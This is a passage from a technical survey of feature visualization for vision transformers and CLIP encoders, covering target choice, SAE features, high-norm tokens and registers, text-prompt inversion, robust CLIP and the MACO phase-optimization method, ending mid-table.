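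The residual stream also lacks preferred axes, and results there are mixed. Zhu and Cangelosi maximized single entries of the residual stream, summed over all tokens, in the first five layers of ViT-B/16. They got dots, lines and stripes from layers 1 and 2 and more complex patterns by layer 5. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that the inputs to attention give roughly meaningful images only in early blocks. Skip connections complicate comparisons between layers. A pattern that raises an entry in one block also raises it in the next, so similar images from neighbouring blocks may show the same computation twice.

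### One patch, all patches or the CLS token

After picking an entry, one also has to choose the tokens at which to read it. In ViT-B/16, the CLS token is a poor target before the last block, even though the classifier uses it as input.

Ghiasi and colleagues kept the CLS token apart until block 12, and accuracy fell only from 84.20 to 78.61 per cent. They computed the inserted token without any image, so it was identical for every photograph, and the model had just one block in which to fill it with information. CLIP seems similar, at least in its first blocks. In the appendix of *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one SAE on the feed-forward output of the second block has about 250 active features for an average token but fewer than four for the CLS token. An image optimized for the CLS token at that depth would probably show very little.

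In the last block, the choice of token matters much less. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on the CLS token and applied it, without retraining, to one patch token at a time. The classifier was right 75.75 per cent of the time on average and 80.16 per cent at the best position. They conclude that all tokens contain roughly the same information by then, which is a little strong because accuracy with the average patch token is still more than eight points lower than with the CLS token, and the test only measures class information.

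They also tested whether a neuron's activation at a patch depends on the pixels of that patch. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activate it most, blacked out all patches where its activation was 0.5 or less, and then blacked out a growing share of the remaining patches. If the activation at each patch depends only on that patch, blacking out half of the remaining patches should leave about half the total activation. This held in every block except the last, where a neuron's activation map does not reliably indicate location.

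Outside the last block, the main choice is between targeting one patch and targeting the sum over all patches. The sum suits textures and works well with jitter, since a shifted pattern activates a different patch. But we can infer little from how many copies of a pattern appear, because the sum rewards repetition even when the neuron responds to a single object. With a one-patch target, the rest of the image can supply context through attention. However, if the image is randomly shifted by up to two patch widths, the pattern has to work anywhere in a region of about five by five patches, which again encourages repetition. A smaller shift would avoid this, but the image would be noisier.

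### Features from sparse autoencoders

SAEs offer a way around the problem of arbitrary axes, since they learn directions instead of relying on single entries. To visualize an SAE feature, the computer runs the image through the ViT up to the chosen layer, passes the activations through the SAE's encoder, and computes the gradient of one feature back through both models. With φ_l for feature *l*, the objective that Flovik uses is

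$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}TV(x)\,\big]$$

The penalties have the correct sign this time. The added term penalizes extreme pixel values, and the method randomly shifts, rescales and rotates the image.

Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 on ten ImageNet classes, then trained SAEs on ResNet-18 and on the ViT's CLS token after the last block. The paper's only synthesized image comes from ResNet-18, where a feature for golf balls produces round objects with dimpled surfaces. For the ViT, Flovik shows heatmaps and finds that suppressing the main feature for "church" cuts accuracy on that class to nearly zero while barely affecting the others. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the feature, but it doesn't show that activation maximization gives a readable image of it. The study by Colin and colleagues is more relevant to that question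 because its participants saw synthesized images of SAE features from several ViTs, though always alongside photographs.

Flovik's encoder has no step that removes negative values, so a feature can represent a class by being strongly negative, and the procedure for finding a class's main feature ignores the sign. If that feature is negative for churches, maximizing it would produce an image of whatever is least like a church, and one should minimize it instead. SAEs that set negative values to zero don't have this problem, but a feature that is inactive on the starting noise may give no gradient.

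An SAE feature also depends on how the SAE was trained. Flovik trained ten SAEs on the same ResNet-18 activations with different random seeds. The SAEs learned distinct sets of features, although suppressing the main feature for a class had nearly the same effect in each. An image of an SAE feature therefore shows a direction that is useful for describing the network, but another SAE might divide the same activations differently.

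People find SAE features easier to interpret than raw neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared the two using photographs with the most active patch marked. Its authors and 16 non-experts rated the examples without knowing which kind each was, and both groups preferred the SAE features in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, which are hard to recognize in a photograph and probably no easier in a synthesized image.

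The same work shows a problem with early features. Many respond to the contents of a few patches, and sometimes only one. For example, a feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies properly within a patch.

This makes random shifts (jitter) counterproductive. A pattern can have 16 × 16 = 256 different alignments with the patch grid of ViT-B/16. If the corner detector tolerates an error of up to one pixel in each direction, it responds at nine of them, or 3.5 per cent. Jitter is meant to remove patterns that only work at one exact alignment, but here the correct result is such a pattern. Shifting the image only by whole patches, or not at all, would preserve it.

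Some features respond to position rather than content. In early layers, some are active on a particular row or column of patches whatever the photograph shows, so activation maximization reveals little about them. They are easy to identify by averaging each feature's activation map over many photographs.

Some features are also caused by parts of the image far from the patch where they are active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that marking the most active patches may fail to explain such features. Activation maximization has an advantage here because the gradient reaches every pixel that can influence the feature through attention.

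### High-norm tokens and registers

In many ViTs, a few patch tokens don't describe their part of the image, although the sum over patches relies on all of them doing so. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that 2.37 per cent of the output patch tokens in DINOv2's largest model had a norm, or vector length, above 150, while most were below 100. These tokens appear from around layer 15 of 40, mainly in uniform background areas.

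Such tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. A linear model predicted a normal token's position correctly 41.7 per cent of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8 per cent of the time. But on a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier that used a single high-norm token reached 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.1 per cent for one that used a normal token. Darcet and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the model reuses uninformative patches as working memory.

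This seems to contradict Ghiasi and colleagues, who concluded that ViTs preserve the location of patches instead of using them to store global information. But they tested this on ViT-B/16, and a problem that affects about one token in 40 could easily disappear in an average. Not all ViTs have high-norm tokens, either. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), but not in the original DINO or the smaller DINOv2 models, so size alone does not predict whether a model has them.

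High-norm tokens could distort a summed objective considerably. Suppose an entry of the residual stream has the value 1 at 250 normal patches and 10 at six high-norm ones. Those six contribute 60 of the total 310, and turning one more patch into a high-norm token raises the sum by as much as doubling the entry at nine normal patches. The optimizer might then create blank areas that trigger high-norm tokens instead of drawing what the entry responds to elsewhere. Feed-forward neurons are less affected because layer normalization rescales each token before it reaches them, but it doesn't restore the information about the patch that high-norm tokens lack.

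Some feed-forward neurons help produce the high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced these tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in layer 6. These "register neurons" are active at all the high-norm positions. By copying a register neuron's highest activation to another patch and setting it to zero elsewhere, the researchers could move the high-norm tokens to any patch they chose. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced the model's ImageNet performance by about 20 per cent, so they are important even though they don't seem to detect any object or texture. A faithful image for one of them might be a blank background, which would be easy to mistake for a failed optimization.

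Darcet and colleagues propose training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens then disappear. DINOv3 has four registers for this reason. For models trained without registers, Jiang and colleagues add an empty token after training and move the high activations there. A simpler option for activation maximization would be to leave tokens above a chosen norm out of the sum. None of these studies optimized images, so it is unclear how much these methods affect the resulting visualizations.

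Siméoni and colleagues found a related problem in their 7-billion-parameter models, where a few entries of the residual stream become extremely large at every patch of every image and grow with depth. Registers do not solve this problem. Removing these entries after training hardly changes the model's performance, so they seem to contain little information. Siméoni and colleagues recommend normalizing the features before use, which should also help when training an SAE. But dividing an entry by a constant doesn't change which image maximizes it, so these entries are best avoided as visualization targets.

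One could also visualize the registers. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2-small. An automated labelling system associated register features with objects and other high-level concepts, and high-norm features with textures and backgrounds. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for the high-norm features.

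These results are weaker than they look. Removing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect (47.05 per cent), so the damage doesn't depend on what the features mean. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues also found no high-norm outliers in DINOv2-small. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the largest norms, which may be fairly ordinary tokens in this model. That could explain why they found texture where Darcet and colleagues found global information.

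The main targets compare as follows:

| Target | What it can show | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Key, query or value entry | In principle, what a head looks for or passes on | Axes are arbitrary; images are mostly noise |
| Residual-stream entry | Simple textures in early blocks | No preferred axes; high-norm tokens can dominate the sum; some entries are large for every image |
| Feed-forward neuron after GELU, summed over patches | Textures, parts and objects, depending on depth | Can respond to several unrelated things; the sum rewards repetition; a few neurons control high-norm tokens |
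| Feed-forward neuron at one patch | A local pattern and the context it needs | Sensitive to random shifts; location means little in the last block |
| CLS token entry | Content of the whole image, in the last block | Contains little about the image in earlier blocks of ViT-B/16 |
| SAE feature | Often a single attribute, such as blond hair | Varies with the SAE's training; early features may need exact alignment with the patch grid |
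| Register-token feature | Possibly high-level content of the whole image | Has no location; evidence comes from one layer of a small model |

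## Visualizing CLIP image encoders

CLIP's image encoders are either ResNets or ViTs, and researchers have synthesized images to activate neurons in both. Because CLIP also has a text encoder, researchers can optimize an image to match any phrase, whereas a classifier's only named targets are its classes.

### Neurons in the ResNet encoder

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP encoders, all ResNets. They focused on RN50-x4, an enlarged ResNet-50 with 2,560 neurons in that layer. A single attention layer follows and merges the positions in the image into one vector.

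For each neuron, Goh and colleagues looked at synthesized images, top-activating images, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comics, spider-themed icons, and the written word "spider". They call such neurons multimodal. A person detector in InceptionV1 responds to faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

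They also sorted a sample of 50 neurons by hand and could interpret 76 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88). Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, and 6 per cent remained obscure. The researchers used all three kinds of evidence, so these figures don't show how informative the synthesized images are on their own. The images sometimes contained something the researchers hadn't known. For example, an image for a neuron that responds to South Africa included the text "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama.

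The method worked less well on the largest CLIP models, and Goh and colleagues could not identify why. All the encoders they describe are ResNets, so this is another sign that the problem is not specific to transformers.

### Steering an image towards a face, text or scene

A neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word is hard to visualize in a single image. Ordinary activation maximization tends to blend the three into an incoherent image or show only one. Goh and colleagues introduced faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose which of the three to visualize.

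To draw the face version, they first collect pictures of faces and train a linear probe to distinguish them from ordinary images, using the activations of a lower layer. The probe's weights *w* are large for activations that are typical of faces. Let *g(x)* be the lower-layer activations for image *x*, and let *f* be the rest of the network up to the chosen neuron, so that *f(g(x))* is the neuron's activation. The image then maximizes

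$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the product is a lower-layer activation times its effect on the neuron, which estimates how much that activation contributes. The extra term rewards face-like activations only to the extent that they drive the neuron.

A simpler version would add *w*ᵀ*g(x)*, but Goh and colleagues got much worse images from it. Suppose the lower layer has an eye detector and a chin detector, both with activation 3 and probe weight 1. The neuron's gradient is 0.5 for the eye detector and zero for the chin detector. Each detector adds 3 to the simpler term, so the optimizer draws a chin even though the neuron doesn't depend on it. The full formula also multiplies by the gradient, so the eye contributes 1.5 and the chin contributes zero.

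Other probes steer the image towards text, logos, buildings, indoor scenes or nature. For neurons that represent emotions, the face probe produces smiles, tears or wide eyes. The researcher chooses the theme, so a face in the picture is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces. Running the face probe on neurons unrelated to people would show how often it produces a face anyway.

### Strong and weak responses

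Goh and colleagues also studied some neurons using images from across their full range of activation. They labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly.

A neuron for East Africa responded less uniformly. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Activation maximization seeks the strongest activation, so it would probably produce an image of a flag and miss the response to ethnicity, which matters more for ordinary photographs and for bias.

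CLIP's responses to text affect how it classifies images. One neuron responds to waste containers and to the word "trash". When researchers wrote "trash" eight times across ImageNet photographs, a classifier built on CLIP changed its label to "waste container" in 95.4 per cent of cases. The same attack with dollar signs, which activate a neuron for piggy banks, worked in 36.4 per cent of cases.

Some concepts have no neuron of their own. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that announced this research, CLIP can often recognize that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies in a direction or some more complicated structure. A text prompt offers a way to target such a concept, because the match between an image and a text is approximately

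$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here *x*_img holds the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, *x*_text is the text's vector and *W* is a fixed matrix. *Wx*_text assigns a weight to every neuron. For example, "surprised" gives the largest weights to a celebration neuron and a shock neuron. The approximation ignores the spatial part of the final attention layer, so Goh and colleagues tested it by raising the activation of the neuron with the largest weight for an emotion word while the encoder processed a blank image. The score for that word rose as predicted.

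### Neurons in the ViT encoder

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their method for feed-forward neurons to CLIP's ViTs. They gave two neurons broader labels than the visualizations alone would support, based on the ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most. The visualization of one neuron, in the tenth block, shows what look like skulls and tombstones, which would suggest a graveyard detector. They labelled it "morbidity" because its photographs also include bloody weapons and zombies. The visualization of the other shows a disco ball, but they labelled it "music" because its photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer.

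The photographs can also correct an interpretation of the synthesized image. One synthesized image shows a crowd of people, but the photographs that most activate the neuron contain many copies of other objects, so it seems to respond more to repetition than to people. A neuron in the fifth block is harder to interpret. Its synthesized image has sharp internal borders, and its top two photographs consist of separate pictures placed side by side. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that it helps match captions such as "before and after", but it could equally well be a simple detector of straight borders.

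They did not see neurons like these in ViTs trained only on class labels. However, they took the photographs from ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on data from across the internet. ImageNet would be unlikely to reveal whether the morbidity neuron responds even more strongly to horror-film posters or to the word "death". Measuring the neurons' responses to images of written words, as Goh and colleagues did, would test whether they are multimodal in the same sense.

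Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out another ambiguity in such labels: a feature labelled "dog" may depend on the whole animal or only on a patch of fur. To tell which, they cut two overlapping crops from a photograph, shifted by one patch, and compare where an SAE feature is active in the area the crops share. The feature relies on local evidence if its activation stays on the same content, and on the wider context if it moves. They average the results over the five photographs that activate the feature most. The same test could guide activation maximization, since a single-patch target makes little sense for a feature whose location changes when the crop shifts slightly.

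In both backbones, late layers contain neurons for abstract themes, but these studies don't show which backbone has more of them or gives clearer images, because the teams used different methods and judged different layers by eye. A neuron in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet feeds almost directly into the image's vector, so its effect on captions is easier to calculate than that of a neuron in the tenth block of a ViT, whose output still passes through two more blocks.

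SAE features may again be better targets than neurons. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* gives examples of features whose top-activating images share a single attribute, such as a water background or visible text.

### Optimizing an image to match a prompt

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start with random noise and a prompt *p*. With *V* for the image encoder, *T* for the text encoder and *A_k* for a random alteration of the image, they in effect solve

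$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\cos\big(V(A_k(x)),\,T(p)\big) - \alpha\,TV(x) - \beta\|x\|_1$$

The published formula has a plus sign before the penalties, which again should be a minus sign. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The alterations rotate, shift and rescale the image, change its colours and sometimes add noise. Optimization takes 3,400 steps. The image is 64 pixels wide at first, 128 from step 900 and 224 from step 1,800, so the broad layout forms before there is room for fine detail.

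Most of the published images come from a ViT-B/16. They are recognizable and combine concepts that rarely occur together, as in "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". Celebrities' names produce recognizable faces, and "a person jumping in a park" produces a blurred figure. The encoder must therefore respond to combinations of these concepts, though the examples don't show how often the method fails.

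Training data seems to affect image quality. Kazemi and colleagues compared ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-text pairs, and the models trained on the two smaller datasets produced poor images. They suspect that dataset size is the reason, but the datasets also differ in content.

The images also suggested biases. The researchers made 100 images for each of several prompts and had another CLIP model classify each image as showing a man or a woman. It classified 98 of the images for "a successful student in university" as men, and all 100 for a nurse in a paediatric ward as women. But it also classified 97 as men for "a person with a low-paying job" and 96 for "a person with a high-paying job", so for these prompts the result looks more like a male default than a link between men and success.

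Many images contained unprompted sexual content. Kazemi and colleagues ran a safety checker on 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names. With OpenAI's CLIP, the checker flagged an average of 66 per cent of images for the five women and 14 per cent for the four men. With an OpenCLIP model of the same design, trained on two billion image-text pairs from the LAION dataset, the averages were about 17 and 11 per cent. With a version trained on an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million pairs, they were 37 and 11 per cent. These differences make the training data a likely cause of the sexual content.

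### What comes from the encoder and what from the prompt

An image made from a prompt depends on both encoders and on the optimizer. Separating their effects makes Kazemi and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

For some celebrities, the text encoder alone accounts for part of the result. Before optimizing any image, the researchers found many sexual terms among the words whose vectors were closest to the name's vector. The 20 words closest to the prompt "a beautiful landscape" were harmless ones such as "scenic" and "mountains", yet the checker flagged the images in three separate attempts, and the words closest to one image's vector were mostly obscenities and slurs. In this case, the problem arises on the image side or during optimization. Rare insults might be the nearest words to any strange image. Finding the nearest words for optimized images that passed the checker would help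 test this. The checker also uses a CLIP encoder, so optimized images could mislead it too.

The prompt "a big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence. If the text encoder gives nearly the same vector to "a big dog chasing a small kitten" and "a big kitten chasing a small dog", no image encoder could recover the difference. Comparing the two vectors would show whether this happens, without synthesizing an image.

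The gender results have a different weakness because optimization exaggerates small preferences. Suppose an image of a male student can reach a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the prompt, and one of a female student 0.40. The optimizer may then produce a man almost every time, although the encoder barely distinguishes the two. The figure of 98 out of 100 therefore indicates the direction of the bias but not its size. Kazemi and colleagues warn that behaviour found by using CLIP as an image generator may not appear in normal use.

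Additional prompts can also shape the result. Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because CLIP's images otherwise tend to spell out the prompt. Such lettering is expected from an encoder with multimodal neurons, for which a written word is a good match. They also gave positive weight to terms such as "octane render" and "volumetric lighting", so the clean, well-lit scenes in their gallery reflect these additions as well as the main prompt. Someone studying the encoder would learn more from the images with lettering.

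### Ordinary and adversarially robust CLIP

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared ordinary CLIP with versions that they had fine-tuned for robustness. One of their two fine-tuning methods, FARE, trains a copy φ of the original encoder φ_orig to minimize

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \big\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \big\|_2^2$$

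The perturbation δ may change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Each training step searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered photograph, then updates the new encoder to reduce that distance. Training uses ImageNet photographs without their labels and lasts two epochs.

For text inversion, the researchers started with a grey image containing slight noise and maximized its cosine similarity with the prompt for 500 steps. They used no random alterations or smoothness penalty, and limited only the image's total distance from the starting point. Ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the robust models produced recognizable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures. The main comparison used ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone, so attention and patch tokens did not cause the noise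 from ordinary CLIP.

The backbone may still affect what kind of artefact appears. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed photographs from their vectors, a robust DINO model with a ViT backbone often produced a pattern of square patches, which they attribute to the patch grid. The robust ConvNeXt models did not show this pattern, though they were also trained differently from DINO.

Ordinary CLIP's images became interpretable when the researchers optimized 32 altered views of the image at once, with random colours, shifts and blanked-out squares, though the robust models' images were still clearer and had less high-frequency noise. This explains why Kazemi and colleagues, and Fort and Whitaker, could get readable images from ordinary CLIP. Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution image also needed random shifts and noise.

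Croce and colleagues prefer the plain method because averaging over many views no longer measures the similarity that CLIP computes in normal use. This objection is fair, but one can address it simply by passing the finished image through the encoder once, unaltered, and comparing its score with those of photographs that fit the prompt. If it scores as high as they do, the encoder matches it to the prompt, regardless of how the optimizer found it.

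An image from a robust model is good evidence of what the ordinary model has learned, though it may not answer other questions about that model. The robust model probably did not learn about famous paintings from two epochs of training on ImageNet without captions, so that knowledge almost certainly comes from the original CLIP.

An image optimized on the FARE model, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, is much weaker evidence of what activates ordinary CLIP than of what activates FARE. Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs from their vectors and used several models to score how similar each reconstruction was to its original. Ordinary CLIP's similarity score was 0.99 for its own noisy reconstructions but only 0.70 for FARE's. FARE's score for the noisy reconstructions was 0.34. The two encoders therefore respond very differently to optimized images, even though the fine-tuning was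 meant to keep their outputs close on photographs. The comparison doesn't include ordinary CLIP's score for two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to say how good 0.70 is.

Fine-tuning also changed how the model responds to normal images. In a test of which of two images is more similar to a third, the ConvNeXt model's agreement with people rose from 87.2 to 90.6 per cent. The fine-tuned model's visualizations may be more readable partly because the model has become more like human vision, and they can hide fine patterns that the original model is sensitive to.

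### The modality gap

Even with robust models, Croce and colleagues got more realistic images when the target was a photograph's vector than when it was a text's vector. They suspect this is due to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of their shared space.

At least one natural image, the photograph itself, matches a photograph's vector exactly, with a cosine of 1, but a text's vector may lie where no photograph's does. Suppose the best photographs of a volcano reach a cosine of 0.35 with the prompt "a volcano". The optimizer keeps raising the score past that, and an image that reaches 0.6 need not look like a photograph, because no photograph scores that high. A text also specifies less than a photograph, leaving out details such as the viewpoint and the colours, which could make the images worse even without a gap between text and image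 vectors. Croce and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, try to reduce the gap directly. They move the text's vector towards the image vectors with an orthogonal Procrustes projection. In its standard form, this finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that best maps a set of text vectors, the columns of a matrix *S*, onto the matching image vectors in *M*:

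$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|QS - M\|_F$$

Such a map preserves the angles between text embeddings, so related prompts stay related. D'Orazio and colleagues also represent the image as a small network whose layers handle different frequencies, which favours broad shapes before fine detail. They obtain images of scenes such as Machu Picchu in mist without fine-tuning CLIP or using a pre-trained image generator. The method combines several changes, so its success doesn't show how much of the difficulty the gap causes. Running it on the same prompts with and without the projection would show how much the gap contributes.

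Other recent studies use inversion for different purposes. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) uses inversion instead of the usual trained component to supply a text-to-image generator with an image vector. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses inversion to study the geometry of CLIP's vectors.

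SigLIP also has paired image and text encoders, so text inversion should work on it in principle, but interpretability work on it has used other methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* extends its analysis from CLIP to SigLIP, but evaluates features by the photographs that activate them. For SigLIP 2, researchers have used decoders that convert features into images.

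## MACO: fixing the frequency magnitudes and optimizing the phase

Fel and colleagues propose magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) to correct the excess of high frequencies in feature visualizations of ViTs. It fixes the magnitude of each frequency in the image at the average for photographs, so the optimizer can change only the phase, which is the position of each wave. The method needs no image generator, and it uses only one set of average magnitudes from photographs.

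### Magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image with a complex number, which one can write in two ways:

$$z = p + qi = r e^{i\varphi}$$

The magnitude $r = \sqrt{p^2+q^2}$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ is an angle that sets the position of its crests. In an image 512 pixels wide, a wave that repeats four times has a wavelength of 128 pixels, so changing its phase by a quarter turn moves it 32 pixels. A wave that repeats 128 times has a wavelength of 4 pixels, so the same change moves it only one pixel.

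The idea of optimizing only the phase goes back to experiments in signal processing. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) combined the phases of one picture with the magnitudes of another, and the result looked like the picture that supplied the phases. When they replaced a picture's magnitudes with the average over a set of images, much of the original remained recognizable. When they kept the magnitudes and set every phase to zero, the picture was no longer recognizable. They explain informally that phase records where things are. For example, sliding a picture sideways changes its phases but not its magnitudes.

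The experiment with average magnitudes matters most for MACO because it shows that a picture can be recognizable even when its magnitudes are fixed. But phase does not always dominate. *Amplitude swapping*, a documentation page for the image-processing library ImagePhaseCongruency, warns that magnitude can matter more for textures whose energy is concentrated in a few waves. Fel and colleagues cite five studies for the claim that people recognize objects by phase, though one of them describes rapid scene categorization in its title as "an amplitude-based process".

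### The algorithm

MACO first takes the Fourier transform of many photographs, such as the ImageNet training set, and averages the magnitudes at each frequency. The resulting spectrum *r* stays fixed and is reused for every image. MACO then assigns a random phase between −π and π to the wave at each frequency and inverts the transform to get a starting image. This image has the average spectrum of photographs, but it looks like blurry clouds because the waves don't line up to form edges.

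At each step, the computer adds random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel, cuts out a random crop of about a quarter of the image and resizes it to fit the network. It computes the unit's activation for this crop, then works backwards through the network, the crop and the inverse transform to find how the activation depends on each phase. It adjusts the phases, leaves the magnitudes alone and repeats the process. With τ now standing for the random noise and crop, the method solves

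$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,a\big(\tau(F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\,\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|F(x)|$$

and the finished image is $F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$.

Take a single wave with the coefficient 3 + 4*i*. Its magnitude is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its phase is about 53 degrees. If the average magnitude at this frequency is 2, MACO would represent a wave with the same phase as

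$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}i\right) = 1.2 + 1.6i$$

From then on, the coefficient can only move around a circle of radius 2. A quarter turn takes it to −1.6 + 1.2*i*, which shifts the wave by a quarter of its wavelength without changing its amplitude.

The derivative that drives this movement is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = -q\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial p} + p\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial q}$$

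Suppose the activation has a derivative of 0.6 with respect to *p* and 0.8 with respect to *q*. It would then rise fastest if the wave grew stronger without shifting, so the 2017 recipe would strengthen the wave. MACO can change only the phase, and the derivative with respect to the phase is −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the wave doesn't change. Fine grain therefore doesn't build up in MACO, however consistently it would raise the activation.

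MACO doesn't need a penalty weight λ or a low-frequency boost. It also optimizes half as many numbers as the 2017 recipe and uses two transformations instead of ten. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps and images 512 pixels wide.

Published implementations of MACO differ in their default step and crop settings. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, which documents a TensorFlow version, gives a default of 32 crops per step, shrinking from 50 to 5 per cent of the image size. Over 256 steps, this comes to 8,192 crops per image. serre-lab's *Horama*, the PyTorch version, defaults to 1,000 steps with six crops each, all between 20 and 25 per cent of the image size. Large crops favour overall layout and small ones favour detail, so these settings alone can make two MACO images of the same unit differ.

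The crops probably also encourage repetition. If an object appears only once in the image, most small crops miss it, so the average activation is low. The optimizer can raise the average by filling the image with copies of the object, which may partly explain the repetitive patterns that *VITAL* reports for MACO.

### Transparency masks

Fixing all the magnitudes also fixes the image's total contrast, at least before any clipping of pixel values to valid colours. If a unit responds to one small object, the optimizer can't reduce the total contrast to leave a plain background. Contrast that doesn't help activate the unit tends to end up as clutter.

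MACO comes with a transparency mask that fades out such areas. At every step *n*, the computer takes the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, drops its sign and adds it to a running total:

$$\alpha = \sum_{n} \left|\frac{\partial a(x_n)}{\partial x_n}\right|$$

MACO's transparency mask keeps pixels with a high total gradient opaque and makes the others transparent. The mask takes almost no extra computation, because optimizing the phases already requires the gradient at each pixel. Fel and colleagues compare it to SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of one photograph. The mask averages them over successive versions of the synthesized image instead.

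Because the mask adds up absolute values, derivatives with opposite signs don't cancel out. If a pixel's derivative alternates between 0.03 and −0.03 for 256 steps, its total is 7.68 instead of 0. A pixel in an unimportant corner with a constant derivative of 0.001 reaches only 0.256. The mask therefore marks places where the activation was sensitive to change during the optimization. It doesn't show whether the final colours there raise the activation, and it includes early steps, when the image was still mostly noise.

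The crops could also bias the mask. If every crop must lie fully inside the image, a pixel near the centre falls into many more crops than one in a corner, so its total grows faster even when both pixels matter equally. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of crops that contained it would correct for this.

### Three scores for class images

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe, which they call the Fourier method, and with direct optimization of the pixels. For each of three networks (a ViT, FlexiViT and ResNet50V2), they made 500 images with each method, optimizing each image to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class. They left out methods that use a trained image generator, because a generator would improve the scores regardless of what the network being studied had learned.

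The plausibility score is the distance from a synthesized image to the nearest ImageNet photograph of the same class, measured between their activations in intermediate layers. Lower scores are better. The score covers one image at a time, so a method could do well by producing images close to one typical photograph per class.

The FID compares whole sets of images. A separate network, Inception v3, turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. With *m* for the mean vector of a set and *C* for its covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, the distance between synthesized images *s* and photographs *p* is

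$$\text{FID} = \|m_s - m_p\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_s + C_p - 2(C_s C_p)^{1/2}\big)$$

If each image were described by a single number, the FID would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it would be 9 + 1 = 10. A lower FID is again better.

The transferability score, in the last column of the table, is the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the synthesized images. For example, an image made for the ViT's "white shark" logit counts as a success if VGG16 also classifies it as a white shark. Fine patterns that exploit a weakness of one network should transfer less well than a picture of a shark.

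| Network | Method | Plausibility distance | FID | Average transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1,920 | 268.59 | not reported |
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.68 | 81% |
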